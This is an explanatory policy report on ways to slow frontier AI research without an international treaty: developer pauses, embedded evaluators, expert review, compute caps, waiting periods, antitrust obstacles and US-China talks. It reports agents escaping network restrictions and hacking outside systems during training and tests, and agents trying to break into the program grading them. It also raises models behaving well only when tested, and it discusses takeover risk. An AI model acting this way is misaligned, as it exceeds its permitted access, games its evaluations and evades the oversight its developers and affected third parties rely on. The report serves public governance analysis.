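# Restraining Frontier AI Research Without an International Agreement: Pauses, Ethics Staff and Expert Review

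## What would be restrained, and what acting alone means

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. These models write software, answer questions in most fields and, increasingly, run as agents, which are programs that pursue a task on a computer over many steps with little human supervision. The companies that train them, called frontier developers, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Since at least 2023, critics and some insiders have proposed temporarily slowing or halting the work so that safety research and public institutions can catch up. No international agreement requires this, so a company or government that wants restraint has to decide whether to act while its rivals carry on.

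Two developments made that decision urgent in 2026. First, AI models began to do much more of the research that produces new AI models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that this had made progress drastically faster since the summer. Second, as *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts, agents in OpenAI's internal training and tests got past their network restrictions between May and July and broke into an outside company's systems. Anthropic later found four cases in which its own models had entered real organisations' systems during tests.

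### How a frontier model is made

Before a developer commits to a new model, its staff test changes to the design, data and training method in many small experiments, each of which takes time on specialised chips. A compute cap limits the computing power a developer may use for a kind of work, such as AI research, so it could slow a developer even at this stage.

Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a model. A program feeds the model a large amount of text, code and other data, has it predict each next piece, and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the error. A pretraining run can occupy a large data centre for weeks or months. That makes pretraining the easiest stage for a government to notice and for a law to define, for example by the amount of compute used. A developer can also postpone a run on its own authority.

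Pretraining produces a model that can continue a text but does not reliably do what a user wants. The developer then trains it further with reinforcement learning, which sets the model tasks with checkable results, such as programming problems, and strengthens whatever behaviour led to success. The developer also trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. Agents acquire much of their skill during this further training, in practice environments that resemble real computers. A restraint at this stage would therefore have to govern how well the developer isolates those environments, who monitors them, and what has to happen after a breach. A law that covered only very large pretraining runs would miss the ability that further training adds to an existing model.

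Once a model works, the developer's staff start to use it inside the company, before or without public release. This is called internal deployment. Staff use the model to write code, run experiments and analyse results, and some of that work goes into the next model. Using AI models to build more capable successors is called recursive self-improvement. Each better model shortens the research on its successor. Recursive self-improvement is "full" when no human takes part. *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, said that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that it was hard to predict how much this would accelerate progress. Outsiders see little of the work on which this belief rests. For a fixed time after training a model, a waiting period would bar the developer from using it to make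 later models more capable.

Release is the only stage that the public sees. The developer either sells access through an app or a programming interface, or publishes the weights so that anyone can download and run the model. It can withdraw access later, but it cannot recall weights once other people have copied them.

Requiring a government licence for each release can limit misuse by outsiders, who can misuse only what they can reach, but it does little to slow research. Suppose a developer finishes a model in January and officials take six months to license it. During those months the developer's staff use the model every day to work on its successor, which may already be in training when the licence arrives. The rule can still slow research a little as a side effect, by delaying the income that pays for it. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe release as the last of potentially hundreds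 of decisions; earlier ones settle which evaluations a developer runs and which incidents it classes as minor. The agent incidents of 2026, for example, happened during training and testing, where a rule on releases does not apply.

### Who the frontier developers are

Most frontier developers are based in the United States. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* include chief scientists or chief executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Thinking Machines and Safe Superintelligence. SpaceX, which makes the Grok models, is also a frontier developer. All are American companies, although Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

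China is the other country that matters most here, and DeepSeek is its best-known developer. The size of the American lead depends on the measure. Global Times' *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026), an article in a Chinese state newspaper, cites Stanford University's AI Index as showing that the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7 percent in March 2026. That figure comes from the Arena ratings, in which users vote for the better of two models' answers, so it is weak evidence of the ability to do AI research. The gap in chips looks much greater. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 20 November that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Bessent's estimate is a guess, and he made it while defending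 American export controls.

### Three ways to hold back

A pause halts a defined kind of AI work for a set time or until a condition is met. A developer can pause its own work, or a government can order every developer in its jurisdiction to stop, in which case the pause is also a moratorium. Milder proposals, which Amodei calls pacing, would slow the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up, while training and technical progress continue. Waiting periods and compute caps could do this. The Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari went much further in late November 2026, calling on Congress to "pause advanced AI development with urgency" and to ban artificial superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported.

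Another approach lets the work continue but puts people inside the company to monitor it. They may be employees, such as ethicists and safety researchers, or people who answer to someone else, such as embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with access close to an employee's. Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting such evaluators in September 2026, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. In Amodei's plan, they would work alongside the company's staff, as some bank supervisors do at banks. They would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine training as well as finished models, so they would see stages that a release rule misses. However, Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that independent evaluators can at present look and warn but cannot stop anything.

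An expert review body is a panel or agency of specialists that must approve work before it may start or continue, as a medicines regulator must approve a new drug before a company may sell it. A developer would submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and the body would accept or reject it. To keep the workload manageable, the body might step in only above a capability threshold, a level of ability, such as skill at breaking into computer networks, at which stricter safeguards are required. Requiring approval only for releases would let the research continue as before, but requiring it for training runs would mean judging a model that does not exist yet.

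### Two tests for any restraint

The binding test is whether a restraint binds at home. Rosenbacke and colleagues define control as the capacity of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge a decision and interrupt it in time to change the outcome. They ask who can stop a training run, what triggers the decision, and whether it would hold if competitors continued. In their view, a satisfactory answer includes an identifiable person, a date, a number that someone else can measure, and a stop that somebody has used or tested under independent observation. They distinguish three degrees of commitment, in which a company publishes its rules, signs a contract that gives an outsider the power to stop it, or comes under a law.

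The Trump administration has an AI accord with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. On 3 December 2026, the White House said that each company would set up its own safety-monitoring team and bring in an outside auditor before the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies "will aim to" have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027. None of the milestones CNA listed would give a named person or an outside body the authority to halt a training run.

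The other test, the rivals test, is whether the restraint still reduces danger if other countries carry on. A restraint can pass the binding test and fail this one. "Acting alone" means something different for a company than for a country. A company that acts alone faces competitors at home and abroad, and a national law can deal with the domestic ones by binding them all at once. A country that acts alone faces developers that its laws do not reach. Amodei's plan follows the same division. Anthropic first admits evaluators by itself, then companies in democratic countries coordinate, with government support where the law makes that difficult, and finally governments seek an understanding with authoritarian states.

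When the danger comes from a developer's own systems, as it did in the incidents of 2026, that developer's restraint lowers the risk whatever others do, at least until work resumes. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that a company which pauses while others continue could lose its place "while the world is no safer", which is too strong for this kind of danger. Their claim is closer to the truth when the danger is a capability that harms everyone no matter who builds it first.

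In the second case, the effect of a pause depends on the country's lead, meaning the time a rival would need, at normal pace, to reach the leader's present level. If the rival follows the same path at an unchanged speed, the pause delays the day anybody first reaches a given capability by the length of the pause or the lead, whichever is shorter. With a six-month lead, a four-month pause delays that day by four months and leaves a two-month lead. A twelve-month pause delays it by only six months and leaves the rival six months ahead.

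Both assumptions can fail. A rival that learns from the leader's published models and papers will slow down when the leader does, which makes the delay longer. Relocation, the movement of restricted research to a place without the restriction, makes the delay shorter because the rival gains staff and money and speeds up. The value of a delay also depends on how people use it. In 2023 Amodei thought slowing down made little sense because researchers could learn little about the risks from the models of that time. He now believes that an extra year or two spent on alignment, the work of making models reliably do what people intend, could greatly reduce the danger.

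### Where talks between the United States and China stand

If the two governments agreed on limits, the rivals test would matter much less. As of early December 2026, they have agreed to talk. They held a first round on AI in the United States in September, chaired by Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report in the Taiwanese newspaper UDN. At a summit in Washington later that month, Presidents Trump and Xi set up a regular dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026) quotes both governments' statements, which give the dialogue's purpose as to "exchange views on risks and benefits". The American text has "SI", for super intelligence, where the Chinese one has "AI". China's foreign ministry said on 28 September that it wanted the United Nations to remain the main channel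 for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

Basic details of the incident channel were still unsettled in mid-November. In October, 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, had listed the open questions in its commentary *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*: which events a government must report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if it does not. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu was still asking what counts as an incident and who would be at each end of the line. Bessent said in November that he expected the next round to cover testing advanced models before their release. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article of 24 November, Gilad Abiri likewise proposed discussing what developers must do before they release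 a system. Neither proposal would limit how much research a developer does or how fast.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day, Trump announced that the two would establish "joint guardrails", but he did not say what these would contain or give a timetable, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent added that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions that use AI. VOA did not find this agreement in any written statement after the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance. This understanding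 concerns the use of AI in war, and Bessent said competition for AI supremacy would continue.

UDN reported that the two sides had confirmed 27 November for the next round of the dialogue, but it is unclear whether they met that day. The process has so far produced no binding limit on AI development, and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times before the Shenzhen meeting that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". The presidents' next chance to go further is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, which Xi will attend, according to Trump's remarks in AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026).

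## The case for developers slowing down on their own

A frontier developer can slow its own work without anyone's permission. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has made the fullest argument for doing so, and on 30 November 2026 he announced that his company had begun slowing down. He believes that one company can change the behaviour of the others by going first, but he does not think voluntary restraint is enough and also wants a law.

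### How one company's restraint might spread

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk from AI is not fixed like the odds of a dice roll, but depends on how developers train their models, how closely they examine them and whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong. Several companies can already build powerful AI, so Anthropic's own care removes only part of the danger. The company therefore also tries to influence its competitors, through what Amodei calls a "race to the top".

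The process starts when Anthropic adopts some responsible practice and engineers choose to work there because of it. Amodei asks each new recruit to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few recruits have done this, he writes, those companies almost always take much more interest in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes create the same pressure. Anthropic also publishes safety methods that others can copy, and risk analyses that help the public judge the whole industry. Competitors don't have to share Anthropic's worries for this to work, as long as they want to hire the same engineers.

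The evidence that companies copy each other's restraint is mostly Amodei's own account of Anthropic's recruiting. There is also a public example of one company matching another: Altman promised in September to admit embedded evaluators, soon after Anthropic did. But admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than postponing a model, so this is weak evidence that delays would spread too.

Amodei acknowledges that in a race to the top, a leading company has more influence over the others but also speeds up the field by staying ahead. In a footnote he adds that the strategy still works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in front. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the AI newsletter thezvi, argues from this concession that Anthropic has less reason to push the frontier, since it can raise standards from second place. He also argues that Anthropic's example encourages competitors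 to race towards superintelligence. He considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate, so he thinks the others gain little by copying them.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued that developers already have a strong incentive to correct their models' behaviour because consumers will not buy a dangerous product, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, a French report from September. That incentive is real for faults that customers notice, but it is weaker for the agent incidents of 2026, in which the people harmed were not the buyers.

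### Why slow down now, and why not stop

Amodei changed his mind about slowing down because the models changed. Models in 2023 could not act coherently as agents or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks. In his September essay, he compared studying them for alignment risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do show these behaviours, so researchers can look for the causes and test remedies.

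Amodei also thinks time is short. In the OpenAI incident in July, the agents acted as a large group and tried to break into the program that graded them. He fears that within six to twelve months a similar but more skilled group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He gives no calculation for this forecast.

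The argument for using the time well depends on whether lessons from present models will carry over to more capable ones, not on that forecast. If the next generation misbehaves for the same reasons, an extra year of study could prevent a great deal of harm. If it fails in new ways, for example by recognising tests and behaving well only during them, then Amodei's 2023 objection applies again, because researchers would be studying the wrong thing.

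Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits in medicine and science, and he believes that developers can build AI safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Amodei thinks AI can be built safely, or of how he would discover that he was wrong. Mowshowitz also points out that the worry about authoritarian states applies only to a pause that those states do not join. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. If not, Amodei's opposition must rest mainly on the benefits of AI and his confidence in its safety, rather than on China.

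### What Anthropic says it has done

Anthropic's main measure is to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no security incident had caused the delay and that the company would extend it if safety progress fell short by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story. Nolan (2026) reported in September, in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, that Anthropic had already paused some training for several weeks after incidents with its own agents. The new delay, by contrast, comes before any trouble with the model concerned.

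Anthropic is using the time to move staff and improve security. Dozens of engineers who used to work on making models more capable have joined teams that work on alignment, monitoring and safeguards, and more than 100 other employees are moving, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). The company now trains sensitive models on isolated groups of computers, which makes their weights harder to steal. It has dealt with more than 18,000 internal security vulnerabilities and is gradually replacing outside software components with its own.

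A second measure is a 14-day waiting period after Anthropic trains any model that "advances the frontier". During that time, staff may use the new model for alignment, safety and security work, but capabilities researchers must wait, though they can keep using the previous model. Amodei calls the rule an experiment and may lengthen the period. He compares it to the control rods that slow the reaction in a nuclear reactor, and he wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days from every frontier developer.

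Anthropic has also held back the general release of new advanced models, and Amodei described the resulting delays as costly, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. According to the technology blog Tech Trenches, the hold covers some newer models until Anthropic improves its classifiers, the programs that detect attempts at misuse.

Much of Anthropic's work continued. It released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. In the notes to his essay, Amodei acknowledges that continuing smaller-scale internal research will make up for part of the delay, though by no means all. Anthropic can, for example, use the weeks before January to run more small experiments and choose a better design for the postponed model.

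### OpenAI's reply

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes a limit on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. The limit would rise as safety techniques improve and as people become more capable. It would apply even to a perfectly aligned system, because, they argue, people may be unable to control something vastly beyond their understanding. Amodei wants more time to make models safe, but he does not argue that a danger would remain after that work had succeeded.

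The limit would work in tiers, with a developer having to show that it had sufficient safeguards before moving past each capability threshold. For the first threshold, Altman and Brockman want the test to be monitorability, meaning how well people can see and understand what a model is doing. They chose it because models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable.

Perplexity would be one of the evaluations used to decide which tier a model belongs to. It measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower number means better prediction. A tester takes the probability the model gave to each actual next piece of a test passage, multiplies these probabilities, and takes the reciprocal of the product. The perplexity is the nth root of that reciprocal, where n is the number of pieces. If a model gave the correct pieces of a two-piece text probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the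 product is 1/16, the reciprocal is 16 and the square root is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely options.

Perplexity has the advantage of being a number, but developers calculate it differently, as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged, according to UA.News. A shared limit would need an agreed test text and way of dividing it into pieces. A deeper problem is that perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, the skill that pretraining teaches, whereas agents acquire much of their ability in later reinforcement learning. A model could become much better at breaking into computers with little improvement in its perplexity.

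The essay sets no numerical threshold or date and names no body to enforce the limit. OpenAI's one concrete step is to publish its perplexity results over time. It announced no delay or waiting period to match Anthropic's. Altman and Brockman do point to September, when OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost". Lotz (2026) recalls in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that the pause came after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access.

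### What critics say about the delay

Tech Trenches mainly objects that Anthropic is the only source for both the plan and the change to it, since nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see pretraining start. But Anthropic's stock market prospectus, filed on 26 October, is some evidence that the delay is real. In it, the company told investors that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new model for more than a month to protect its weights from theft. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so the blog accepts that Anthropic postponed something. The prospectus does not settle how long the delay will last, but it shows that Anthropic had made the decision before its shares began trading on 19 November, so the essay reported an existing delay.

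Tech Trenches also objects that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough to resume. Amodei has neither published a measurement nor named an outsider to determine when that point is reached. Researchers have no agreed measure of alignment, so any number the company chose today might be a bad one, which is a fair reason not to rely on a single score. But Anthropic could still publish a list of the tests and security work it intends to finish and let an evaluator report on each item. Without that, the delay fails the binding test, because nobody else can say whether Anthropic has kept its word.

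The 14-day rule has a similar weakness. Amodei suggests that an evaluator could judge which work counts as capabilities research, but he does not say that anyone will check compliance or publish a log of who used the new model. The line between safety and capabilities research is often unclear. For example, a better method for spotting errors in a model's reasoning helps safety researchers find deception, but it also helps developers train a more capable model. Anthropic now has embedded evaluators, so it could make the rule checkable by giving them the usage records.

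The objection that competitors will gain comes partly from Anthropic itself. In June, its research institute wrote that a lone pause "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider public deliberation that is missing. It warned that everyone could be less safe if a slowdown let the least cautious developers catch up. According to *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026), the company said then that it expected to slow down if other leading developers verifiably did the same. By November, Anthropic no longer made a short delay conditional on others slowing down.

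Slowing down could still set a developer back considerably. Amodei calls six weeks substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that falls behind also loses some of the influence that the race to the top depends on, so each further week of restraint weakens the example it is meant to set. Amodei's best reply is that a short delay does little enough damage that a company could repeat it. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, but this is poor evidence that investors welcomed the delay, because index funds had to buy the stock at that day's close.

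### Why developers cannot simply agree to slow down together

If every leading developer postponed its next model by six weeks, none would lose its place. But competition law makes such an agreement legally risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds, including bare agreements to limit output, as illegal per se, meaning that they condemn them without considering their justification. Felstead explains that a joint pause has this form, since competitors would be promising each other not to develop or release products.

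A good motive may not be a defence under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger public safety. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because the Sherman Act assumes that competition produces better results and does not let an industry decide otherwise. A court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks to people who are not customers. Felstead doubts that a company's lawyers would want to test this through years of litigation, in which a losing defendant pays three times the damages.

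The more effective a pause is, the greater the legal risk. Felstead considers a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities and notifies other developers, who pause similar models until the problem is fixed. Companies that sign a pact to do this risk per se treatment under antitrust law, but if each decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement and little legal risk. In an intermediate version, each company contracts separately with the same auditor. This is easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still reduce another's output. The features that would make a pact reliable, such as notification, verification and penalties, would also help a plaintiff prove that it exists.

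Some specialists are more optimistic. According to Clubic, David Lawrence, a former policy director in the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that an agreement increases output if it prevents a catastrophe. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies chose a risky description and could have emphasised joint work on safety protocols, with slower releases as a by-product. The law firm Holland & Knight's guide *AI Pacing Agreements* similarly distinguishes a promise to slow down collectively from joint investment in safety research by companies that each set their own timetable. Joint investment would be safer in court, but it would not guarantee that any company slowed down.

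Rivals can also break competition law by agreeing not to improve a product. The European Commission fined carmakers about a billion dollars for agreeing not to go beyond the legal requirements on emissions technology, even though their joint work on that technology was lawful. American permission for an AI slowdown would not bind the Commission.

On 18 September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google in an American court, alleging an agreement to slow the improvement of competing products. The complaint rests almost entirely on public statements, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). The plaintiffs treat Amodei's September essay as an offer and Altman's answer as an acceptance. They also cite Altman's remark that OpenAI would not wait for an antitrust exemption, and a statement by Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy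 chief, that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Lehane maintained that the three did not need a waiver for their safety work, as Business Today reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*. The plaintiffs do not claim that the safety concerns are false. Their allegations are unproven, but the complaint shows that a company risks being sued if it publicly calls on competitors to follow its example.

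### What government permission would change

Guidance is the mildest form of permission. A company can describe a planned collaboration to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge it. The letter would give some reassurance, but state attorneys general and private plaintiffs could still sue. In 2014, the antitrust agencies advised companies that sharing technical information about cybersecurity threats was unlikely to cause antitrust problems. That guidance is only a partial model because, as Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes, it does not settle whether competitors may coordinate on the pace of development or the timing of releases.

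An exemption passed by Congress could also protect a defined kind of agreement from private lawsuits. By early October, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption, according to Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption sounded like a way to keep competitors out. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse. When a business lobby asked a panel of antitrust experts, most opposed an exemption but thought guidance would be useful, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). One of them cited a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division,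 offered to meet any frontier developer with a specific concern.

The third possibility is a law that orders developers to slow down. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution because a company that obeys a binding statute is not conspiring with its competitors. But the restraint would no longer be voluntary, and the companies would lose control over its length and conditions.

### What a voluntary slowdown needs

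A developer that wants others to believe it has delayed training needs someone else to have seen its original plan. It could show an embedded evaluator its training schedule before changing it, and also share its conditions for resuming and its records from any waiting period. The evaluator could then report whether the company had kept to those conditions, without publishing commercial secrets. This requires no agreement with a competitor, so it would create little antitrust risk.

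The delay also has to be short enough for the company to survive it. Amodei estimates that American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models and only a few months ahead of each other. A six-week delay would use up a small part of the lead over China and perhaps half of the lead over an American competitor. American competition therefore limits how long a single company can delay more than Chinese competition does. For a longer delay, the other American developers would have to slow down too, either voluntarily or because a law requires it.

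If China does not slow down, Anthropic must also keep its weights secure, because it could lose much more than six weeks of its lead if they were stolen. Its work on isolated computers therefore matters to the lead as well as to safety. Even with secure weights, the delay will not have helped if a Chinese developer or an American competitor is the first to lose control of a dangerous system, unless that developer has adopted the safety methods Anthropic worked out during the delay.

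## The case for a pause or speed limit set by one government

A law can make every American developer slow down on the same day, so that none falls behind the others or risks an antitrust suit. Some proposals under discussion in late 2026 would halt AI research outright, while Amodei's would make a developer wait two or three months before using a new model to build its successor.

### Why a law might work where example fails

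The non-profit 80,000 Hours explains in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) that when one company holds back, its domestic rivals can release a better model and win customers, investors and researchers. Every company might therefore prefer that they all slow down, yet refuse to go first. OpenAI has said in its safety framework since 2025 that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. Anthropic's six-week delay shows that a company will sometimes go first, but six weeks is much easier to accept than the extra year or two that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the danger.

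A law also binds companies that don't follow others' example. Amodei argues that a single company that ignores voluntary standards could endanger the public, so he wants compulsory rules like those for aircraft and medicines, according to the Spanish-language technology site Diario TI. The law he proposes would cover only frontier developers, let states set stricter rules, and leave companies open to civil lawsuits. Diario TI also cites a TechCrunch report that a draft bill from Anthropic, which became public in October, would have overridden state laws. If so, Anthropic was recently lobbying for something weaker than Amodei, its chief executive, now recommends.

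80,000 Hours points out that people could keep using existing models such as ChatGPT and Claude during a pause on developing stronger ones. Developers would still earn income from these models, but they would have to pay for data centres planned around future ones.

### Pause first, then negotiate

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress and writes detailed scenarios, wants the United States to go much further than Amodei does. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, its researcher Eli Lifland (2026) argues that the government should pause AI research as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks fail and China's leadership seems determined to race to superintelligence whatever happens, he says the United States should resume as slowly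 as it can without losing to China, while doing what it can to slow China down. The group calls this fallback Plan B.

AI Futures Project hopes instead for an agreement called Plan A. In its scenario *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments together postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction.

Lifland and Amodei disagree mainly about how much time safety requires. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. He therefore sees a national pause as a way to get an international agreement, whereas Amodei seems to think domestic measures could achieve most of what is needed. Neither can cite a measurement that would settle this, since nobody knows how hard it will be to align a system more capable than its makers.

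AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August, gives several reasons for the United States to pause before any agreement, even though this might look like giving away a bargaining chip because China would benefit without signing anything. China also wants AI development to be safe and might follow. If it doesn't, American officials will have learned how to run a slowdown by the time an agreement becomes possible. Chinese developers also learn from American ones, partly through distillation (training a model on another model's outputs), so an American pause would leave them with fewer new models to learn from and fewer new methods to steal. The United States could also speed up again if China were about to take the lead.

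The last reason, that a pause can serve as a bargaining tool, depends on a credible threat to resume research. Chinese negotiators who doubted that Congress would lift the pause could prolong the talks. The threat is more convincing if the law sets the conditions for ending the pause and if developers keep the staff and equipment they need to restart.

In August, the group's members disagreed about when to begin. They were confident that aggressive slowing would be right once AI could fully automate software engineering, for which their median forecasts ranged from 2027 to 2030. Some thought that starting immediately would clearly help, while others expected little or no benefit. All supported trying milder limits immediately to gain experience. In the group's example, which uses invented but plausible numbers, racing at full speed carries a 75 percent chance that AI irreversibly takes over.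 A careful American regime that still kept the country ahead of China would reduce this to around 40 percent, which is still a risk that few people would accept.

The part of Plan B that would slow China has partly begun. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department issued a rule on chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that these chips provide about a fifth of China's computing power for AI. Suppliers now need a licence to send chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. ChinaTalk doubts that the department will enforce the rule fully.

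### A full moratorium

A moratorium on frontier research needs a definition of what has to stop. In the AI Futures Project's version, developers could use their computing power only for inference for outside customers, which means running existing models to answer their requests. Any chips not needed for this would stand idle. Inspectors would only have to check whether the chips were serving customers, without judging whether a particular experiment was dangerous.

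Companies could still prepare for the end of the pause. They could generate and store large amounts of training data before it began. During the pause, their engineers could look for ways to run models more efficiently, which takes thought as well as chips. A developer could also pay an outside company to have a model attempt thousands of tasks, grade the results and send them back as training material. The group would therefore forbid developers to buy AI-generated data or train on records of their customers' use.

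A second way to define the halt is by the amount of computation used in training, which officials can estimate from the number of chips and the length of the run. However, developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. A fixed threshold does not account for these efficiency gains, so models below it become more capable every year. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz quotes a staff member at the evaluation organisation METR, speaking personally, who thinks that a very large part of the recent acceleration comes from these gains.

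In the essay *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, the blogger felipecalerof objects to any absolute pause because nobody can time it well. If the pause comes too early, safety researchers spend the extra time on models that teach them little, and nobody learns when the dangerous period will begin. The blogger prefers limits that officials can tighten or relax as evidence comes in. The AI Futures Project sees a full pause as a stopgap until better rules are ready, but it warns that governments that wait for the right moment may miss it. By the time everyone agrees that AI can automate programming, more dangerous abilities may already exist.

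### A compute cap on AI research

A compute cap would let research continue with less computing power. The AI Futures Project suggested that developers use at least 70 percent of their computing power to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research whose results they publish. A developer with 100,000 chips would then have at most 5,000 for everything else, including training new models.

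The easiest way around this would be to label capabilities research as safety research. The group doubts that a regulator could tell the two apart, so it would require companies to publish their safety work. A company that used the safety allocation to improve its models would then pay for the experiment and share the result with every competitor. However, companies would avoid using their most valuable code in work they had to publish, which may make that work less relevant to real products. The group would therefore start at about 5 percent, small enough to be harmless even if all of it went into capabilities. Auditors could approve exceptions for code that revealed the design of a model.

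A percentage cap also loosens as a company builds, because if a developer doubles its number of chips, 5 percent of the total doubles too. The felipecalerof essay instead proposes an absolute limit on the computing power a company uses for research. Companies below the limit would pay a tax that rose with their use. A separate limit on each training run would make it harder to hide a large project.

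How much a cap would slow progress is uncertain. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* notes that each step up in ability requires several times more computing power than the last. If each step needed ten times as much, a developer that gave up 90 percent of its research chips would fall only one step behind where it would have been. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models slower growth in computing power rather than a single cut. In its model, progress depends on computing power and better algorithms, and researchers also need computing power to discover those algorithms. Halving the growth rate of computing power halves the growth rate of AI's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. A horizon that had been doubling every four months would then double every eight.

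Both results would be too optimistic if AI models could keep improving their own software without more chips. The time-horizon model assumes they cannot. A cap is therefore less reliable after AI research is automated, when the danger it is meant to limit is greater.

Amodei prefers safety review to compute caps. He would have an agency block models that pass a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety, which requires reviewers to judge whether the safety work is good enough. Lifland prefers caps because officials can check them without making that judgement.

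### A legal waiting period

A waiting period limits the use of a new model rather than its creation. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would apply only to models with significantly greater capabilities. Safety work would be exempt, and a qualified agency could make the period much longer. Applying the rule to any use of a model requires knowing only when the model's training ended and whether the work counts as capabilities research.

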